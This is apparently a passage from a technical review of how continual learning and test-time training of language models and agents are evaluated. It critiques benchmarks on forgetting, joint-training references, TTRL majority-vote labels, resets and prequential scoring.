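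A cleaned version of the test weakens this result considerably. Many of the "changes" in the original test were only edits to formatting or lists. Harrington and colleagues removed unsuitable categories, used a language model to filter out cosmetic edits, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The losses on stable facts then largely disappeared, including SDFT's. SFT and SDFT learned almost none of the new facts, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Because the cleaning changed both the training data and the scoring, we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two caused the original losses. If noisy edits in the training data caused them, a deployed agent could lose stable facts in the same way, since its logs will also contain noise.

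In the third test, the data drifted slowly. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62% by the end, and Cartridges stayed at 55–58% on both past and future years. GRPO got worse on both, probably because share prices are a very noisy reward. SFT stayed near chance, and ACE fitted past years better but failed on future ones.

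The evidence for SDFT's improvement is weak. When only one future year remains, the test contains 50 reports, so 62% accuracy is 31 correct predictions, compared with about 25 from guessing. Chance could produce a difference of that size. A model that always predicted a rise could also do well in a year when most shares rose, so the test needs that strategy as a baseline.

The fourth test concerned changes the agent makes itself. In a simulated Gmail, for example, it might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. A program checks each step, and every step must succeed. The test covered only two of the methods, ACE and supervised fine-tuning. ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model had failed every task longer than one step. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded on 40.0%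 of three-step tasks, 20.0% of five-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

The smaller model trained in advance on successful recordings from larger models, and its weights stayed fixed during each task, so these figures do not show an agent learning from its own actions as it works. ACE did learn from the agent's own attempts, but without a separate set of test tasks. The experiment shows that training can prepare an agent for an environment that its own actions keep changing.

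No method was best across the four tests, and Harrington and colleagues warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking. SDFT's results on new domains and on changed facts show why a benchmark needs to test both.

### Joint training as a reference

Forgetting scores compare a model with its own earlier performance, so they do not show how well it could have done with all the training data available from the start. Joint training, which mixes all the tasks throughout training, provides that reference point. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models either jointly or sequentially, for the same total number of steps, on five sequences of reasoning tasks, two in text and three with images. The scores below are average percentages over all tasks in the sequence, and the backward transfer figures are for plain sequential training.

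| Sequence | Before training | Sequential | Sequential with prompt replay | Joint | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles, 10 tasks | 17.5 | 49.9 | 63.3 | 65.3 | +1.6 |
| Algebra, 6 tasks | 43.2 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | −1.1 |
| Images: quantities, 4 tasks | 24.8 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 30.9 | −7.2 |
| Images: spatial reasoning, 6 tasks | 24.1 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.6 | −1.5 |
| Images: positions, 4 tasks | 28.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 35.3 | −4.2 |

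On average, sequential training lost only 2.47 points on earlier tasks but reached just 88% of the joint training score. The sequential model had also learned too little in the first place, which is clearest on the puzzles. Later training slightly improved its performance on the earlier puzzles, yet its final score was 15.4 points below joint training.

Prompt replay closed most of that gap. It replaces up to half of each training batch with prompts from earlier tasks, and the current model writes new answers to them. On the puzzles, replaying the old answers instead gave 47.5%, which was worse than no replay. Prompt replay reached 64.5% even when it replaced only 5% of the prompts.

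Another result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, reached 65.0% on the puzzles and nearly doubled what the model gained from direct training on each one. Restricting change improved learning by a surprising amount, so the plain sequential run may have been unstable or unlucky.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning to finish within the limit of 1,024 tokens per response. On one puzzle about measuring water with jugs, the untrained model found the best solution but kept rechecking it until the response ended without an answer. After training, it reached the same solution in fewer words and gave the answer. Luo and colleagues attribute transfer between tasks to shared reasoning, but shorter reasoning and reliable answer formats would also transfer.

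The image results are harder to interpret because the questions have four options and the untrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. One method, FIRE, ended at 0.4% on the quantity tasks, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. Prompt replay averaged 103% of the joint score over all five sequences, but about 98–99% without the quantity tasks.

On spatial reasoning, the method that penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model reached 42.4%, compared with 31.6% for joint training, so joint training is not an upper limit either. However, the joint model was trained for only 500 steps and might have done better with a longer run.

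Simple joint training is a poor reference when facts change. If the training data from November and February give different answers to the same question, mixing them teaches the model both. A fairer reference would be a model trained on only the latest answer to each question.

### Longer work with frozen weights

*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer and more realistic work than these benchmarks. It contains 120 sequences of five assignments each, written by more than 50 professionals. In one sequence, an engineer lists bug fixes for a processor design, tests one bug, adapts the fixes to an older version, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use results from earlier ones. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and to pass it must meet every item on a checklist, which has 27 on average.

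All 17 systems in the study have frozen weights and can learn only by storing notes, skills and other information outside the model, so the results provide no evidence about weight updates. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission per level. In a second run that allowed a revision after feedback, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 sequences.

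Scores fall steeply along the sequences. In the run with feedback, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of sequences and reached the end in 8.3%. But an agent that fails one level automatically fails all the later ones. When Claude Opus 5 reached level two, it passed that level 66% of the time, and the equivalent rates for levels three, four and five were 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates do not decline steadily, but they do not prove learning, because the sequences that remain may be the ones that suit the agent best.

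The comparison between the two runs measures the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. The paper acknowledges that isolating learning would require a matched run that clears the agent's stored knowledge before each new sequence.

A test of weight updates on this benchmark would also have to keep the agent framework fixed. With feedback, the same six models averaged 28.2% in one framework and 16.8% in another, a larger difference than most training methods are likely to produce.

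### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence.

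Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to what the model already does. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards outside answers, which may be very different from its own. If this relationship held generally, developers could estimate forgetting from the new task without testing old skills.

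Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents. Each model first learned one of two tasks by GRPO and then trained on the other. The table gives success rates after the second stage.

| Second-stage training | ALFWorld, old task (74.4 before) | WebShop, new task (2.8 before) | WebShop, old task (64.3 before) | ALFWorld, new task (24.2 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
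| GRPO | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| TSRL with GRPO | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

GRPO preserved the old task almost perfectly in both directions. Fu and colleagues' own method, TSRL, did even better; it adds an expert's example only when all eight of the agent's attempts fail. However, supervised fine-tuning also learned the new tasks less well than GRPO, so the methods were not compared at equal new-task performance. Better training settings might have improved supervised fine-tuning's scores on both the old and new tasks.

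Later work raises the serious objection that the forgetting measured in earlier studies may depend on the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting than people think. Some studies of forgetting use a fixed training recipe, and others choose the learning rate by new-task performance alone. The paper cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates reduced the damage to general abilities while new-task performance stayed comparable.

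Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on answers from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B, forgot less broadly than Gemma-3-12B, and it beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews related studies in which supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when its examples were close to the model's own output. These results suggest that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on responses like the model's own, which does not require a reward.

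Other evidence suggests that KL divergence does not fully explain forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the supervised model, despite a larger KL divergence. The two methods were comparable when the models had adapted only a little to the new task, but with more adaptation, supervised fine-tuning reorganised the model's internal circuits much more. A small change in outputs on the new task therefore does not rule out forgetting, so developers still need to test old skills directly.

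Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting under many common settings, but how much less is uncertain. A fair comparison would try several learning rates for each method and compare old-task scores where new-task scores are equal. It should also include tasks with unreliable rewards, since training on share prices with GRPO lowered accuracy on both past and future years.

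## Measuring test-time training on single tasks and within long episodes

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is handling a task, and how long the change lasts determines what a score means.

### One update, step by step

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, describe a simple version for agents that call tools:

1. An input arrives, such as a request that the agent should meet by calling one of several functions. The system has no correct answer for it.
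2. The system converts the model's probabilities for the possible calls into scores that add up to 1. If the top two scores are less than 0.95 apart, it treats the model as uncertain. Otherwise the model answers without any training.
3. For an uncertain input, the model writes a similar request and an answer to it.
4. The system trains a LoRA adapter on that one example.
5. The adapted model answers the original input.
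6. The system restores the original weights before the next input.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on four tool-use benchmarks from 54.7% to 60.1%. Extra computation also helped the frozen model, which achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 58.1%, when it answered each input five times and took the most common answer. Training and voting together reached 61.9%.

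On SealTool, one of the four benchmarks, the method scored 72.4%. Putting the generated examples in the prompt instead gave 68.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's 13,000 training samples gave 70.2%. Acikgoz and colleagues point out that their method needed only 190 samples, 68 times fewer. But ordinary fine-tuning happens once, while this method trained again for about two in three inputs, so at that rate it would pass 13,000 samples after about 20,000 inputs.

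### What the reset changes

Let θ₀ be the original weights, xᵢ the input at position i, and U the update. The weights that answer input i are

$$\theta_i = U(\theta_0, x_i) \;\text{ with a reset}, \qquad \theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1}, x_i) \;\text{ without one}$$

With a reset between items, the result on each item depends only on that item and on chance. An evaluator can shuffle the items, run them in parallel or remove a faulty one without affecting the other results. The average result estimates how well the procedure would do on another item of the same kind, and its margin of error can be calculated in the usual way.

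If the agent's weights aren't reset between items, its result on item 100 also depends on the 99 items before it. One misleading input can lower every later score. A test of 500 items in one order is a single run of a learning process, so estimating the margin of error requires several runs in different orders. The average also depends on the length of the test. An agent that improves steadily from 40% to 60% over 100 items and then stays there averages 50% on a test of 100 items and 58% on one of 500.

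A reset has to remove everything the system has learned, including the optimizer's running averages and any stored notes. To check this, an evaluator can run the same item at the start and at the end of a long sequence, many times each, and compare the results.

Systems also differ in when they reset. If a system keeps its weight updates through a 50-step episode and then discards them, the episodes are independent of each other, but the steps within each episode are not.

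### Training on the test questions

Some methods need many inputs at once, so they keep their weight changes throughout a test. The best-known example is test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on a benchmark's questions without using the answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the weights using 32 of the answers.

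On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, training lasted 80 episodes, and the final weights were then tested on the same problems. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but on the science test GPQA it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The model trains on the exact test questions, though without being given the correct answers. If an episode is one pass through the set, the model writes 5,120 answers to each AIME problem before the scored attempt.

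This is legitimate when the task is to answer a fixed batch of questions. If a company has 500 unsolved problems and wants the best answers to them, a system may train on all 500 before answering, and its score on them measures what the company will get. The main comparison is then with a frozen model whose final answer is the majority vote over many attempts. Zuo and colleagues find that a single answer from the trained model is right more often, on average, than the original model's majority vote over 64 answers.

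The same score is misleading when ranked against the scores of models that saw each question once. It also doesn't predict performance in next year's competition, or in a service where each user expects an answer before the next question arrives.

An evaluator can separate these cases by splitting a benchmark in half at random, training the model on one half without labels, and scoring it on both. Suppose the frozen model gets 30% on each half, and the trained model gets 60% on the half it practised on and 45% on the held-out half. Then 15 points of the 30-point gain carry over to new questions, and the other 15 come from practising on the questions it was tested on. Swapping the halves and repeating the test would check that one half was not easier.

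To test transfer, Zuo and colleagues train a model on one benchmark and score it on others. They report substantial improvements, so at least part of what the model learns is general. But benchmarks differ in difficulty and format, so we cannot tell from these results how much of what it learns is specific to the questions it trained on.

Some of the general part may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. As with Luo and colleagues' puzzles, the model may partly have learned to finish within the limit, here 3,072 tokens. Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on MATH-500 with the true answers and got a similar learning curve. They take this as evidence that majority votes are nearly as good as labels, but the curves would also be similar if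 much of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limit.

### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote can only reinforce what the model already tends to answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case of two possible answers. If the model gives the correct one with probability ρ, then the probability that a vote over m samples differs from the model's true majority answer is at most

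$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

More samples therefore make the vote more stable, but not more accurate when ρ is below one half. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote over three samples is wrong 65% of the time, and one over 65 samples is wrong about 95% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards a popular wrong answer, which gains a larger share of the vote each round. Rising agreement among a model's answers is therefore not evidence that the model is improving.

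Zuo and colleagues explain why training can still work on hard questions. On AIME 2024, the majority answer, which serves as the label, was correct for only 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received zero reward. However, the 92% figure overstates how informative the rewards are. If 12.9% of a model's answers are correct, giving every answer zero would make about 87% of the rewards correct and teach the model nothing. The accuracy of the positive rewards would be a more useful measure.

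### Updates inside a live episode

In a long episode, an agent can train on what has happened so far. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) call their version agentic test-time training (aTTT) in *No Time Like the Present*. Every five steps, the system takes a short text from the episode and trains an adapter to predict it. The text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from the environment, or a summary of progress written by the base model. The adapter persists until the episode ends, and the next episode starts from the original weights.

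The training uses no reward and only makes the chosen text more probable. This is risky when the agent is stuck. An agent that keeps opening the same cabinet produces text about opening it, and training on that text makes the agent more likely to open the cabinet again. The researchers found that in failed episodes, the word overlap between each training text and earlier ones rose early and stayed high.

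Their remedy gives repeated phrases less weight in the loss. For each token, the system looks at the three-token phrases that contain it and counts how often each has appeared in earlier training texts. If f is the largest of these counts, the token's weight is

$$w = \max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right)$$

A token gets full weight if its phrase is new and a quarter of that if the phrase has appeared three times. The weight reaches its minimum after 19 appearances. A new object name in an otherwise familiar sentence can therefore still affect the update.

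The table gives success rates in percent on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 22.4 | 50.7 |
| Once, before the episode | 2.6 | 22.6 | 52.4 |
| Agent's own text, equal weights | 2.1 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
| Agent's own text, reweighted | 3.6 | 24.3 | 55.7 |
| Observations, equal weights | 4.3 | 21.7 | 51.0 |
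| Observations, reweighted | 4.5 | 25.0 | 55.5 |
| Summaries, equal weights | 4.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, reweighted | 4.8 | 26.7 | 54.3 |

The largest gain over no training is 5.0 points, or seven tasks out of 140. Many differences between neighbouring rows are within the noise, but reweighting beat equal weights in all nine comparisons. On 150 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, training on reweighted summaries raised success from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 62.7% for a 27-billion-parameter one.

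Putting the same summaries in the prompt did not help. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% this way, below its score without summaries (50.7% in the main results and 51.4% in an appendix). Mirtaheri and colleagues found large gains from supplying attempts from earlier rounds as context, but a summary of the current episode mostly repeats what is already in the agent's context.

The 140 ALFWorld episodes took 28.3 minutes with training, 1.9 times the 14.6 minutes they took without it. This ratio understates the extra computation, because separate processors did the training while others ran the agent. A fair comparison would also give the frozen agent extra hardware, for example to make several attempts at each task.

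Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that aTTT mainly preserves abilities the model already has and teaches it little. The pattern of gains supports this. The weakest model still failed almost every task, and the 27-billion-parameter model gained little on ALFWorld, where it rarely got stuck. It gained more on the repair tasks, where its training texts were about six times as repetitive. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without training, it kept picking them up and putting them down until it ran out of steps. With training, it took the same first eight steps, then carried the first bar to the bin and finished the task in 14 steps.

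A direct test would run the frozen agent many times on each task. If training helps only on tasks that the frozen agent sometimes solves, it is preserving existing competence. Success on tasks that the frozen agent never solves in, say, 50 attempts would suggest that the trained agent has learned something. Random weight changes of the same size are also worth testing, since almost any disturbance might break the agent out of a loop.

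### No single method works everywhere

The best text to train on differed between models in the aTTT experiments. The choice of training method seems to matter even more. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, applied each of three methods to every input in a stream of 176 questions. TLM trains on the input text, SEAL trains on inferences the model writes from the text, and TTRL trains on majority votes. Lu and Kankanhalli also trained a model to decide, for each question, whether to answer directly, train a new adapter or reuse an old one. This model could choose from five training methods, including these three.

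The table gives the frozen 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent and the change in points under each approach.

| Questions | Frozen | TLM | SEAL | TTRL | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 0 | −36.8 | +10.5 | +17.5 |
| Code | 25.0 | 0 | −23.6 | −4.2 | +16.7 |
| General reasoning | 16.7 | 0 | −2.8 | 0 | +20.8 |
| Grid puzzles | 0 | 0 | +4.8 | 0 | +38.1 |
| Logic games | 36.7 | 0 | 0 | +23.3 | +36.7 |
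| Medicine | 40.0 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +16.7 | +20.0 |
| Short passages | 4.0 | 0 | +42.7 | +4.0 | +34.7 |
| Books | 10.0 | +76.7 | +10.0 | 0 | +13.3 |

No fixed method helped across the board, and SEAL did serious damage in mathematics and code. An evaluation on passages alone would have made SEAL look excellent. Overall accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.0% with the learned choice, compared with 33.5% for TTRL, the best of the three fixed methods. (The paper's overall score for TLM, 26.0%, does not fit its gain on books. Weighting the rows by their number of questions gives 30.3%, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

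The TTRL results on logic games and medicine also provide some held-out evidence. Each set had 30 questions, and the system needed 16 before it could train. The gains of seven and five questions therefore came almost entirely from questions not in the training data.

We can infer little about ordinary use from the sizes of the gains. Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately built about 65% of the benchmark from questions on which training had helped during screening. In the full MATH-500 set, only 7% of questions met their criterion for a large gain. The frozen model also had to answer questions about passages and books without seeing the text, so a model with the document in its prompt would be a much stronger baseline.

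This selection also affects the balance of help and harm. Over three runs, the learned choice corrected 141 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones, which was about 5% of the only 135 that the frozen model had right. If the same share went wrong in a workload where the frozen model was right 75% of the time, the loss would be almost 4 points. If training could help with only 7% of the questions, that loss would cancel more than half of the possible gain.

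The best decisions also depend on the model. With the same training recipe, the learned choice lowered a Llama model's mathematics score by 10.5 points. The adapters persist from question to question, but all the tests used one fixed question order.

### Resetting as a baseline for long runs

The strongest evidence for testing resets comes from image classifiers. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that keep adapting to unlabelled images as conditions change, for example from fog to rain. Most of these methods train the classifier to be more confident in its own predictions. The paper introduced a benchmark of 7.5 million images per run, ten times as long as the usual one, and a simple baseline, also called RDumb, which uses an existing method called ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 training steps.

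| Method | Usual benchmark | Longer benchmark, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent: trains on every image | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA: restores a few random weights at each step | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA: trains only on confident, varied predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for moving the weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb: ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

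ETA looked stable and beat every earlier method on the usual benchmark, but on the longer one it ended up far worse than a model that never adapted. EATA did better on the longer benchmark, but with a different type of network it scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% of the unadapted model, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

Resetting reduced accuracy only slightly because ETA adapted quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 200 steps. The reset interval had only a moderate effect. On separate test data, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

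*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. The drop affects anyone using the system at that moment, so an evaluator should report accuracy just after resets as well as the average. But neither objection is a good defense of a method that scores below RDumb on average.

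Language agents learn from richer signals than a classifier's own confidence, so they may not collapse in the same way or as quickly. But TTRL and aTTT also train on the model's own output and can reinforce its mistakes. A test of persistent updates should include a copy of the agent that uses the same update rule but resets to its original weights at regular intervals. If this copy does as well as the agent that never resets, the agent has gained nothing from its older experience. The run also has to be long, since ETA's collapse did not show up in 750,000 images.

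## Scoring an agent on a stream of tasks while it learns

When weight updates persist from one task to the next, each task is both a test item and a training example. Prequential scoring, or test-then-train, records the agent's score on each task before the agent learns from it. Philip Dawid (1984) proposed the approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, and its name blends "predictive" and "sequential". His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains that no observation contributes to its own forecast, so the method avoids the inflated scores that come from testing a model on its own training data.

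### One task at a time

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommend the method for classifiers that learn from a continuous flow of data. For an agent, it works like this:

1. The agent receives task i. Its weights, θᵢ₋₁, reflect only the tasks before it.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The evaluator scores the attempt, and that score is final.
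4. The agent receives feedback, such as a test result or a user's correction.
5. The update rule turns θᵢ₋₁ and the new experience into θᵢ.
6. Task i + 1 arrives.

If sᵢ is the score on task i, the average over a stream of N tasks is

$$\text{stream average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(\theta_{i-1})$$

The average success rate over the whole run is the share of tasks the agent got right, which is often what a customer pays for. But each task is attempted by a different checkpoint, so the average mixes how fast the agent learns with how good it becomes. Suppose one agent succeeds on 30% of the first 10 tasks and 50% of the next 90, while another succeeds on 30% of the first 60 and 75% of the next 40. Both average 48% over 100 tasks, but the second is much more likely to succeed on task 101.

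Gama and colleagues point out that early mistakes can weigh heavily on the average, and they describe two ways to discount them. A sliding window averages only the last w tasks. A fading factor α, slightly below 1, shrinks the weight of all earlier tasks whenever a new score arrives:

$$S_i = s_i + \alpha S_{i-1}, \qquad N_i = 1 + \alpha N_{i-1}, \qquad \text{faded average} = \frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

With α = 0.9, a task ten places back counts about a third as much as the latest one. In the example, a window over the last 20 tasks would give 50% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

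Recent averages are noisier because they include fewer tasks. Gama and colleagues calculate a worst-case bound under which an average needs 18,444 observations to be within one percentage point of its true value with 95% probability. For 44 tasks, the same bound gives a margin of about 20 points. Several attempts at each task reduce the noise, but a window of ten tasks from a single run is very weak evidence. A learning curve averaged over several task orders is more useful.

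When a stream repeats tasks, the average success rate partly measures how well the agent does with practice. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, uses a stream with five episodes per task and averages success over all of them. Four of every five episodes are therefore on tasks the agent has already attempted, so the average mostly reflects practice on those tasks. An average over first attempts only would measure transfer from other tasks.

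### Late and missing feedback

Feedback on real work often comes late. A reviewer may take three days to check a code change, and the agent may handle 50 more tasks in the meantime. The score still belongs to the checkpoint that wrote the change, so the evaluator has to record which checkpoint handled each task. The delay also slows learning, since none of those 50 tasks can benefit from the review. An agent will therefore learn faster on a benchmark with instant feedback than it would in such a job. To measure the effect, an evaluator can delay all feedback by a fixed number of tasks and see how far the stream average falls.

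Gama and colleagues note that when some feedback never arrives, prequential scoring still works if the evaluator uses only the cases with a known outcome. However, those cases have to resemble the rest. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, and users report 80% of its failures but only 20% of its successes. The evaluator then receives reports of 24 failures and 14 successes, and would calculate a success rate of 37% instead of 70%. Checking a random sample of tasks would avoid this bias.

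When a person helps with the task, the evaluator also has to decide which attempt to score. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a user and an agent work on each task together, and the agent updates after the session. The score covers only the first result the agent produces alone, judged against the final version of the grading criteria. This keeps the user's help out of the score. However, the evaluator can't compute the score until the session ends and the criteria are final, and the first attempt may lose marks for missing a requirement the user added later.

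### Copying the recent past

Neighbouring tasks in a real stream often have the same answer. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found that this can badly distort a prequential score. It tested a "blind" classifier, which ignored the photos and repeated recent labels, on streams of photos ordered by timestamp. On CGLM, a dataset with 10,788 landmarks, repeating the last label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing, presumably because people upload several photos of one landmark in a row. On CLOC, where the task is to identify each photo's location, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

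Trained networks can learn the same trick. One such network, OverAdapt, trains only its last layer and only on the latest photos. It scored 82% on the CGLM stream, but by the end it recognised only 5% of test photos from across the stream. A network that trained all its layers on random samples of past photos recognised 42% of the test photos, but an evaluator with only the prequential scores would have chosen OverAdapt, because the other network scored 34% on the stream.

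Hammoud and colleagues propose testing on a photo S places further ahead instead of the next one:

$$a_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here f is the classifier, x a photo and y its label. S is the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does about as badly as random guessing, which was 256 photos for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. With that gap, OverAdapt's score on CGLM fell by about 70 points, while the network trained on random samples kept its score and ended up higher. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, 2013) had already reported dependence between neighbouring items in stream data and proposed a measure that allows for it.

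Copying is sometimes the right thing for an agent to do. If five customers report the same bug in one morning, the agent should reuse the first fix, and the score should count five successes. But that score isn't evidence of what the agent could do with next month's bugs. A stream of a few dozen tasks is too short for a gap of 256 tasks, and shuffling the order only spreads related tasks out. An easier check is to run a frozen agent whose context contains only the last successful attempt. If it does nearly as well as the learning agent, most of the gain comes from copying.

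### Weights and context on the same streams

Mirtaheri and colleagues used prequential scoring to compare weight updates and context. Their 109 tasks form four streams: 22 bug reports for one Python library, 21 chores with file apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to repair on a financial database. They ran each stream in five random orders. The agent first attempts each task 16 times with the same weights and context, and its score is the share of those attempts that succeed. It then learns from them and makes one or two more rounds of 16 attempts, which give it more experience but don't count toward the score. The score on a task therefore reflects only what the agent learned from earlier tasks.

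The context methods replay complete past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. Some keep the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, and others keep only successes. At the token limit, some drop the oldest attempts and others stop adding new ones. Keeping only successes and adding no more at the limit worked best on average, so every row with context in the table uses that policy. The table shows success rates in percent.

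| Learning method | Library bugs | File chores | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

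Context beat weight updates even under the worst of its four policies, which averaged 43.5%, so its lead does not depend on picking the best policy after the fact. The case for adding GRPO to context is weaker. GRPO raised the mean under all four policies, by 3.0 points on average, but under three of them it helped in only 13 or 14 of 20 paired runs. If GRPO were equally likely to help or hurt, it would help in 14 or more of 20 runs about 6% of the time. Under the fourth policy, which kept failures and stopped when full, it helped in all 20. GRPO also added 6.4 and 4.3 points to context on two other streams, of 32 and 64 tasks respectively, though each ran in only one order.

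SDPO's poor results may partly reflect its settings. It got 48 attempts and three training steps per task, while GRPO got 32 attempts and eight steps.

Context also helps quickly, and early gains raise the average over a stream. On the library bugs, the policy that kept failures and stopped adding attempts when the context was full ran out of space after about four tasks. From then on it held attempts at only about three tasks, yet it averaged 35.6% over the stream, compared with 13.4% for the frozen agent. If most of the benefit comes from a few early examples, weight updates might catch up on longer streams. GRPO alone matched context only on the database stream, which is twice as long as the others but also differs from them in other ways.

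Some streams also make it easy to copy earlier solutions. The file chores come from seven templates with three variants each, so 14 of the 21 tasks appear after another variant of the same template. The laboratory tasks are of only two kinds. Context produced large gains on both streams, but without a copying baseline we can't tell how much came from reusing solutions and how much from knowing the environment.

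### Skipped checks

Records of the agents' actions suggest why context and GRPO might work well together. With past attempts in context, the agent looked up less code, read less documentation and finished in fewer turns. Skipping these lookups makes sense for facts that hold throughout an environment, but not for details that change from task to task. On the last database task in one ordering, none of the 16 attempts with context tried a query before submitting, whereas the frozen agent and the GRPO agent always did. (All of them failed anyway, because the grader required the rows in an order that the prompt didn't mention.) With GRPO added to context, the share of attempts that tried a query first fell and then recovered as the stream went on.

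One of the file chores was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among the user and three roommates. In one attempt with context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. In one attempt with GRPO added, it requested the correct $29.75, read the requests back and then submitted. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with GRPO added. It inspected the result before submitting in 6% of attempts with context alone and in 44% with GRPO added.

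The checks may not have caused the improvement. In that attempt, the amount was already right before the agent checked it, and more than half of the 16 successes involved no such check. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause, and they suggest experiments that require or suppress the checks. An attempt can also count as a success even when the agent does the task incorrectly. In one laboratory attempt, the agent measured the temperature of a pot instead of the melting point of chocolate. It passed because the right box was the one for any reading above −10°C.

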